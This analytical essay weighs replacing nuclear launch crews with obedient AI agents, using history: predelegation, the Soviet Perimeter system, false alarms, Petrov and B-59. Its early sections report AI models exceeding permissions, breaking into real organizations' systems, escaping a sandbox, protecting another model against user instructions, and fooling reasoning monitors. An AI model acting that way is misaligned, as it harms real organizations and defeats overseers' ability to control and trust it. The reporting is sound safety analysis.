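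The Opus 4.7 episode is a small example. In all four runs of the same exercise, the model attacked the same real company. Nobody had coordinated the runs, but they used the same model and instructions and had the same setup error.

A government could buy its agents from several independent providers, as Forethought advises for military systems, but it would have to check that the underlying models were different. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for instance, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Different models can also share weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that the neural networks then in wide use were commonly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

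A second AI agent isn't an independent check on the first if it relies on the first agent's account of events. In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later gave the record to monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the monitors concluded from that reasoning that no real harm was taking place. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behavior reliably. Anthropic has also published case studies of models that acted against a user's instructions, in some cases to protect another model.

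### Models that exceed their orders

The argument so far has assumed perfectly obedient agents, which real ones are not. In the same September account, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test runs. Milder cases also occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a model that worked around a data restriction and another that wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website, both with minimal effects.

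Newer models act outside their permissions less often. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Anthropic rated its November model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. In tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the low rating.

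In the four incidents from the exercises, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, but they were too persistent in trying to complete those tasks. Their behavior resembles what happened at Malmstrom in 1962 more than a mutiny. An agent ordered to have the missiles ready by morning might work around a safety device that was in its way, as Colonel Andrus's men did with the launch system.

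It would be hard to prove that an AI agent's chance of a rogue launch is small enough. An error rate of a few percent in tests designed to provoke bad behavior doesn't measure that chance. Suppose the standard were one in a billion, as it is for premature detonations in normal conditions. Engineers would need about three billion realistic trials without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95 percent confidence, that an agent acts without orders less often than that. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, all from tests and training rather than launch posts.

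Attackers have meanwhile gained better tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error made the test somewhat easier. The older model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security firm Irregular.

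Nuclear command systems should be among the hardest targets, and many have no connection to outside networks, but isolation can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

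Putting AI agents into the launch chain could also make the network easier to attack. Much of the US nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the government would first have to replace that equipment. Avin and Amadae describe a general conflict between security and autonomy: engineers secure a system by limiting its functions and connections, but an autonomous system needs many of both.

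### From launch crews to engineers

Truly obedient agents would eliminate the risk from soldiers' own motives and judgment at every post the agents took over. The remaining risk would shift to people who can forge or steal an order, write the standing instructions, or change the model. Some would be outsiders, but the most dangerous might be engineers and code-holders with legitimate access.

These insiders could affect far more of the force than a launch officer could. A disloyal Minuteman officer needed accomplices and could at most help to launch one squadron's missiles. An engineer who hid a loyalty in a model used throughout the force could affect every post at once, and if a code-holder helped to forge an order, there would be no officer down the chain of command to hesitate over it. Rules that require several people to act together would therefore have to cover changes to the models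 and the handling of codes, as they now cover the weapons.

Few people are ready to enforce such rules. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. It added that commercial firms, largely outside direct government control, drive the technology. The Personnel Reliability Program was developed for people who guard, maintain and fire weapons. If obedient agents were in the launch chain, it would also have to cover programmers who may never have seen a nuclear weapon.

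## How retaliation is guaranteed

A government that relies on retaliation fears that an attack will kill or cut off its leader before anyone gives the order to launch, or that the people who receive the order will not act. Governments have prepared for the loss of the leader by giving permission in advance and by automating parts of the launch. To guard against unwilling subordinates, the United States has relied on having more missile crews than it needs, and the Soviet Union built a way to bypass its crews.

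Obedient agents would solve the problem of subordinates unwilling to retaliate, but not the loss of the leader. If an attack killed everyone entitled to command them, they would not act unless their government had predelegated authority to them.

### Permission in advance

American planners knew how exposed the president was. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered an attack while the president was in Washington. In the passage Feaver and Geers quote, the president could either command the forces until the warheads hit or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

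Legal succession would be slow. The presidency passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, then down a long list of other officials. One nuclear attack could kill many of them, and few would know the war plans. The military could instead pass command down through its own ranks. Feaver and Geers doubt that the Supreme Court would accept this, and warn that it could produce "multiple presidents" if officials higher up regained contact and then lost it again.

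They prefer predelegation to both. The president keeps the legal authority, decides how strict the conditions should be, and takes back control when communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build it at all.

President Eisenhower began authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, starting with those for air defense. These were the easiest case because they are useful only for a very short time and would explode mainly over American and Canadian territory. His broader authorization of May 22, 1957, only set guidelines. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) publishes the detailed instructions that followed, which officials revised between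 January 1959 and May 1960.

The instructions covered a missile attack on the United States from a submarine, an attack on a major American force, a large assault on an area abroad where such forces were stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. They mostly applied to conventional and nuclear attacks alike. If Warsaw Pact armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

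Eisenhower worked on the drafts himself because he feared that loose wording would let commanders assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of American weapons or try to expel American forces.

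Predelegation's main weakness remained despite these precautions. A commander with predelegated authority can make an unauthorized launch look authorized, because he cannot wait for Washington to send an unlocking code and must already have everything he needs to give a launch order. Feaver and Geers conclude that the arrangement is tolerable only if commanders act with complete integrity. Burr reports that Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders, though LeMay's broad reading of his own powers suggests that at least one of them needed oversight.

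Predelegation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. A commander authorized to use nuclear weapons when the president is unreachable can still decide not to. Britain's "letter of last resort" also relies on an officer to act. The prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each missile submarine with instructions for a nuclear war. The letter normally stays in a safe, and the navy destroys it unread at the end of the tour. In a nuclear war, an officer who had just learned that the government was gone would have to open the safe and carry out the wishes of a prime minister who was probably dead.

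### The Furtherance papers

By 1964 the American instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". According to notes from a White House meeting that March, if commanders could not reach President Johnson, the vice president would decide, and if there was no vice president, the power would pass to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The country had no vice president then, and the law put the Speaker of the House, not McNamara, next in line. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the arrangement did not strictly follow the rules.

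The instructions had a more serious problem, which Johnson's advisers asked him to fix on October 14, 1968. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. This applied regardless of which country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional, small or accidental.

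The new instructions let commanders strike one country and spare the other, allowed a limited response, and called for answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old version "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

Since the early 1960s, a living president had been able to leave a country out of the main war plan. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions contained no such exception for China. So for several years, the United States would probably have retaliated less selectively if its president was dead. Several presidents and their staffs had reviewed or inherited these orders, and Burr could not determine why nobody had corrected them sooner.

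This order was unsound, which is easy to overlook because the legitimate authority wrote it years in advance and in calm conditions. A perfectly obedient commander would have answered a Soviet accident by destroying Chinese cities. A human commander might have balked, although no record shows what any of the commanders would have done.

The public record does not settle whether predelegation still exists. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of it, but Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that versions of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that when the first documents came out in 1998, unnamed sources said some elements remained, while the White House declined to comment. Officials may have carried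 out the 1976 plan only in part, or a later administration may have restored what they revoked.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders and went further toward automation. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the launches were an exercise of Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand.

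In his account, the general staff, the highest military body, first sent a message to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it let the station work on its own. Instruments there checked for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they detected both, the equipment assembled a launch order with the unlocking codes and sent it by buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets at those sites, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads, then flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. In the 1984 exercise, one of these command rockets flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and triggered the launch of a missile in Kazakhstan that landed on the Kamchatka peninsula.

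*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Soviet and Russian command, confirms that a signal from Perimeter could launch missiles in silos without any action by the duty officers. Blair wrote that this was also true of missiles on trucks. A Soviet launch officer's refusal would therefore have made no difference once the command rockets were in flight. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too, but Perimeter did not operate them.

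Sources disagree about whether a person or an automatic system would launch the command rockets. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records conflicting accounts from two insiders. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that the system was switched on only in a crisis, and that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would then trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had designed such a trigger with his staff, said that the chief of the general staff had rejected it after Korobushin advised against it, and that it "was never realized".

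Both interviews survive only as notes, and both men were in a position to know. On balance, the other evidence favors Surikov. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, designers first planned for the command rockets to fly automatically if nobody stopped the countdown in time. Officials gave up the idea because they feared they might be unable to stop it. In Blair's version, a small team had to be present to carry out mechanical steps. In a 2009 Wired article, as summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, authority passed to one man in a hidden bunker. West Hawaii Today (2012) called the system "partially automatic" and said it entered combat duty in 1985.

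The system most likely had people in the bunker and none in the silos. Those in the bunker could order retaliation only if the supreme commander had given permission beforehand, the equipment confirmed that it had lost contact with the commander, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on national territory. This was predelegation with sensors added, and it moved the power to refuse from many launch crews to a handful of people who would be cut off from the outside world and would know that nuclear weapons were exploding in their country.

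Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and expects an attack to destroy the means of retaliation has a reason to fire at once. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet radar could confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively, which made striking first look better. Perimeter's designers intended it to relieve the pressure to fire at once. The leader could switch it on, wait, and cancel if the warning proved false. A guarantee of retaliation can therefore protect against an unsound order if the leader trusts it enough to wait.

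The Soviet system also had a check at the top that the American one lacks. The command network would not pass on a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. Because there would be no such signal before a first strike, staff at the central command post had to create it by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the minister of defense. This made it hard for one leader to start a nuclear war alone, even though Soviet engineers had cut the lowest-ranking people out of retaliation.

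### Proposals for automatic retaliation

In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand. They argued, as *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts, that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to an attack. If a strike could cripple the command system before the president made a decision, deterrence would suffer, so they thought the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

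The danger is real, but the shortage of time makes automation riskier as well as more attractive. Perimeter's sensors were built to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system that had to respond before the warheads landed would depend on early-warning systems, which produced several false alarms during the Cold War. Engineers also have very little real data on nuclear attacks for training an AI system, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out.

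The Pentagon does not appear to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that such use was "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although some projects continued, including in cybersecurity.

Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to be most interested in automation, since they have the most to gain from accepting its risks. North Korea fits this description because it has a small arsenal and a leader whom its enemies might try to kill. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could mean that a machine decides, but it could equally refer to standing orders for officers, which would make the law a public form of predelegation.

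### Two votes out of five

The American missile force's voting rule is a simpler protection against disobedience. Two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch, so a few refusals cannot block a genuine order.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each crew refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The launch fails if all five crews refuse, which has probability *p*⁵, or if exactly four refuse. There are five ways to choose the one crew that complies, so four refusals have probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*). The total chance of failure is

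*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*).

If each crew has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the launch fails about 0.7 percent of the time. If that chance is 50 percent, the launch still fails only 19 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true chance of refusal, and surveys of soldiers offer only indirect evidence, but the squadron could usually launch despite a lot of scattered disobedience.

An attack would use up much of that tolerance. If it destroyed some of the launch centers, the survivors would still need two votes.

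| Crews still able to vote | Chance of failure if each refuses 20% of the time | Chance of failure if each refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |

These figures are too high for a force whose aircraft survive, because an airborne command post can also supply a vote. They count only withheld votes and leave out the "inhibit" command that Abrams described. Knight-Boyle's account implies that this command could not stop a properly authorized launch, but if it could, the chance of failure would be far higher.

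The most important assumption is that the crews decide independently. All five receive the same message and have had the same training, so whatever makes one crew suspicious, such as a launch order arriving on a quiet afternoon with no sign of a crisis, may well trouble the others. If each crew had a 20 percent chance of refusing and all five always made the same decision, the launch would have a 20 percent chance of failing, about thirty times the chance with independent crews.

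The result is similar when the crews' refusals are only partly correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something about the order makes every crew refuse, and that otherwise each crew refuses independently about 11 percent of the time. Each crew's overall refusal rate is still 20 percent, but the launch now fails 10 percent of the time, almost always because of the shared doubt.

Replacing silo crews with obedient agents would make retaliation only slightly more certain if human refusals were scattered, since the voting rule already allows a launch despite them. It would make a much bigger difference if crews were likely to doubt an order together. An order that many crews doubt is also the most likely to have something visibly wrong with it, though crews could share a mistaken doubt about a justified one. Fewer people above the crews authenticate the president and transmit the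 order, so a refusal by one of them could stop the whole force.

### Making an adversary believe it

Retaliation deters only if an adversary expects the leader to order it and subordinates to carry it out. If the adversary puts the chance of an order at 80 percent and the chance of obedience at 90 percent, it will put the chance of retaliation at 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). Perfect obedience would raise that figure only to 80 percent, because the doubt about the leader would remain.

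Doubt that the leader would carry out a nuclear threat is often the greater problem, because once two countries can destroy each other, carrying it out invites the destruction of the leader's own country. Threats on behalf of allies are especially hard to believe. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can still swerve. An automatic launch system commits a leader to a nuclear threat in the same way, by taking away the final decision. An obedient agent removes doubt about whether crews will follow a launch order, but the leader can still choose not to give one.

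Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. Their respondents read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

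In the first experiment, in 2023, 800 British participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was under human control. A second experiment in 2024, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

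Politicians reacted differently. Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 British members of parliament, each of whom saw both threats. They thought nuclear use about equally likely, at 39 percent for the automated threat and 38.5 percent for the non-automated one. Yet they were 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

Oddly, the threat worked better without being more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure how likely a machine was to retaliate, since nobody can bargain with one, and chose the safer course. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as alarming as an automated launch system. The survey did not test either explanation.

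*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects modest, at 9 points for the politicians and just over 13 for the public, and stresses that many respondents did not change their minds. The scenario concerned a threat in support of an invasion, whereas an American Dead Hand would be meant to answer a nuclear attack. A survey also cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. Because the experiments compared a computer with a leader, they offer some evidence that removing the leader's choice can strengthen a threat, but none about removing the choice of subordinates.

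They also confirmed that the system existed and was on, and a real adversary would lack that confirmation. If claiming to have an automatic system brings an advantage, a government can make the claim without building one. A true claim would be hard to prove, because showing an enemy the source code might reveal a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims could still persuade, for example if spies confirmed them or if they came from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Even partial belief might make an opponent more cautious.

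Feaver and Geers note that revealing some details of predelegation helps deter an enemy, but revealing too many helps the enemy defeat it. Washington kept its predelegation instructions secret for decades. Moscow also hid its Perimeter system, which could ensure retaliation but do little to deter an enemy that did not know about it.

A government that replaced its crews with obedient AI agents would also have trouble convincing anyone that they would launch when ordered. Successful drills would prove little, since human crews also turn their keys in drills but might refuse in a war. Foreign inspectors who examined the models closely enough to confirm their obedience might also learn how to forge an order the models would accept.

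## When subordinates' doubts mattered

Drills cannot show whether crews would fire in a war, so people who want to keep human judgment in the launch chain usually appeal to history. *Nuclear Weapons and AI*, by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), argues that on several occasions human judgment prevented a nuclear strike that someone had ordered or that the rules called for.

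In the best-known cases, people's doubts kept false warnings from going further and may have kept a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. But in the well-documented cases, no subordinate refused a genuine launch order from a national leader.

### False alarms in the United States

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to records published by the National Security Archive. Wright explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the display had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Other headquarters had the same picture, so it didn't look like a local fault.

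The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on their highest alert. But the satellites had not detected any launches, and after six minutes the leaders on the emergency call decided against retaliating. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for tests had somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

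The next alarms came in mid-1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent other headquarters a message that "000" missiles had been launched. On June 3, a fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the message reported two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines and the president's command post taxied into position. The Pacific Command's own airborne command post took off, for reasons that remain unclear. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

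The same fault recurred three days later. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that officers contained the second alarm before it escalated to a threat conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again.

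In each case officers doubted the computer displays with good reason, because the sensor data did not match them. Comparing the two was their job, so they were not defying anyone. If they had passed the alarm on as confirmed, Carter would have had a few minutes to decide, and no record shows what he would have done.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was apparently ready to recommend retaliation. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that a call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was about to call Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had reported no launches. In this account, sensors reduced a danger that the person nearest the president had increased.

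The story depends on what Brzezinski told Gates, and its date is uncertain. Gates's account has usually been linked to the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) places Brzezinski's call on June 3, 1980. The date bears on whether officials described the 1979 alarm accurately. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarizes a press report in which officials said they had been skeptical of the alert and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders. That statement was misleading if Brzezinski's call came during the 1979 alarm, but it may have been true if the call came in 1980.

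Brown warned Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people read the data. Sagan, who studied the Malmstrom case, thought this too confident. The same alarm during a crisis, or during a Soviet missile test, might have made officers more nervous. Blair argued that plans to launch under attack, which the United States adopted in the late 1970s, had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

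Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, sides with Brown and cites a Senate committee's report against the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 do seem to have fallen well short of causing a launch. But they all came when Washington had no other reason to expect an attack, so they are little evidence of how the same officers would have performed during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

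### Petrov's guess

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a center near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported with "high reliability" that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported several more. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Petrov doubted the reports because he had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and because neither telescopes nor radar confirmed the launches. He told his commanders that the alarm was false.

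Petrov decided in less than five minutes and largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He guessed right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, RFE/RL reports. Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely, praised him, and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

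Historians and analysts mostly accept Petrov's account of what he did, but they disagree about what would have happened if he had reported a real attack. Blair, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button."

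Podvig makes the more detailed case. The computer had already sent the alert up the chain automatically, and Petrov could neither approve nor stop a launch. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alert. If all of them had believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have come after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which would not have happened because the alarm was false.

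But frightened leaders might not have followed that procedure. If Surikov was right, they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack. Perimeter, which was meant to let them wait, had reportedly not yet entered service. Even so, a mistaken launch would have required several more people to make the same error while the radars showed nothing. Petrov probably removed one of the conditions for a disaster, but he did not prevent an imminent launch.

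Petrov's decision still took nerve, as Podvig acknowledges. The Soviet military was proud of its computerized system, and he was a junior figure in a rigid hierarchy telling his superiors that it was wrong. But the purpose of his post was to assess the satellite data, so he was obeying his orders when he contradicted the machine.

### Permission to fire on B-59

The submarine B-59 came closer to a nuclear explosion than either country's warning centers did, because the people on board had a weapon and some authority to use it. It was one of four Soviet submarines sent toward Cuba in October 1962, each with a single nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack broke open the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). This was a form of predelegation to men who would often be out of contact.

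On October 27, American ships surrounded B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow three days earlier, but the submarine captains later said they never received the message. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, described the next hours in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and officers were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. After an especially loud explosion, he shouted that war might already have started and gave the order to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

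Savitsky did not fire it. In Orlov's account, he got his anger under control, consulted two other officers and decided to surface. The officers were Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

Other veterans place the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced. Savitsky climbed the conning tower in the dark with Arkhipov, and American aircraft flew over at 20 or 30 meters with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered an emergency dive and called for the torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive that a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and could see that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

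According to *Seconds from Midnight*, The American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, the delay on the stairs gave Savitsky and Arkhipov time to see a message from the destroyer *Cony* apologizing for the aircraft's behavior. This version gives less weight to Arkhipov's judgment and more to a stuck lamp and the American captain's politeness.

The sources also disagree about how close B-59 came to firing. Ketov said that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News compares the accounts and, citing Plokhy's book, reports that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo in tube 1, aimed at the *Cony*, and that the crew afterward closed the tube doors. Plokhy used the recollections of Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. Unlike Ketov, both were on board, but neither saw the exchange on the tower.

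Arkhipov did see it, but said almost nothing about it. He gave his only known public account in Moscow in 1997, partly to rebut a journalist who he thought had slandered the Soviet navy. He never mentioned his own role, and said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the submarine. But he indirectly confirmed the danger, suggesting that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it.

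National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the popular version, in which Savitsky could fire only if all three senior officers agreed, and Arkhipov alone refused. Neither Orlov's recollection nor Arkhipov's talk mentions such a vote. An early news report by Isachenkov credited Savitsky with controlling his own temper. At most, the testimony supports the conclusion that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready at least once and that Arkhipov probably helped change his mind.

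The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, wrote that if Savitsky had fired, the US Navy would probably have answered with nuclear depth charges. No one knows what Washington and Moscow would have done after that.

Nobody in Moscow had ordered Savitsky to fire, so Arkhipov didn't refuse an order from the national leadership. He saw that Savitsky was wrong to believe the conditions for using his weapon had arrived. Arkhipov's doubt protected the never requirement against a colleague's mistake, but that mistake also shows how a human officer can add to the risk.

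### An order with the right codes

The closest thing to a refused launch order is a story from Okinawa, where the US Air Force kept nuclear cruise missiles in 1962. John Bordne, a missile mechanic there, made it public more than 50 years later. Tovish (2015) set out Bordne's account in *The Okinawa Missiles of October* after a long interview and more than 50 emails.

Bordne said that in the early hours of October 28, a major at the island's operations center read out a routine time check and weather report, followed by a string of code. For the first time, all three parts of the code matched the crew's, which meant an order to launch its four missiles. The other crews on the island, with 28 more missiles, heard the same broadcast.

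The crew's captain, William Bassett, was suspicious because the forces were at the second-highest state of alert, and a launch order should have come only at the highest. The crew wondered whether an enemy attack had already begun, but there had been no explosions. And three of the four targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett asked for the message again, pretending it had been unclear, and the major calmly repeated it.

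Meanwhile a lieutenant at another launch center, whose targets were all in the Soviet Union, ordered his crew to go ahead with the launch. Bassett had two armed airmen sent to shoot him if he tried to launch without further authorization. Bassett then telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level or cancel the order. The major canceled it. Bordne said that a court-martial followed and that the major had to retire.

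Very little supports this account. Six other airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites disputed it to Stars and Stripes, and Air Force historians found no record of it. One of the airmen objected that Bordne could not have known the targets. Another said his team, which checked the launch crews' work, would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, which first reported the story, relied on a second, anonymous member of Bordne's crew. When Stars and Stripes found him, he said he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. Bassett died in 2011.

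Sagan warned that missing records would not disprove the story, since the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events. Blair found it plausible and knew of similar mistakes. During the 1967 Middle East war, he wrote, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received an actual attack order instead of an exercise order. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one, which Blair knew because his superiors briefed Minuteman crews on it. In both cases the message failed the code check, so codes and message formats exposed the error rather than anyone's suspicion.

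Those errors make a mistaken order on Okinawa easier to believe, but they don't corroborate the tunnel, the armed airmen or the second broadcast. The story rests on one witness, whom several colleagues dispute, so it is too weak to count as evidence that crews resist launch orders. Even if every detail were true, Bassett would not have refused a presidential order. In the story, the major sent the order by mistake, without any national leader's approval, and Bassett asked the question a careful officer should ask about an order that looks authentic but isn't.

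### Doubts about the president

Three defense officials reportedly worried about a president's orders themselves. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's first defense secretary, had to deal with an actual order. In 1969 Nixon wanted to put nuclear forces on alert to suggest to his adversaries that he might do anything. Laird made excuses about exercises and readiness and hoped Nixon would forget. A press report excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) says Nixon persisted, and cites Sagan's finding that a bomber carrying nuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident during the operation. Laird's delay failed even though an alert order left him far more time than a launch order would have.

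Defense Secretary James Schlesinger acted before any order arrived. In August 1974, the Watergate scandal was about to end Nixon's presidency, and aides feared that he was becoming unstable. The same press report gives the most dramatic version, in which Schlesinger told the military to bring any emergency order, especially a nuclear one, to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

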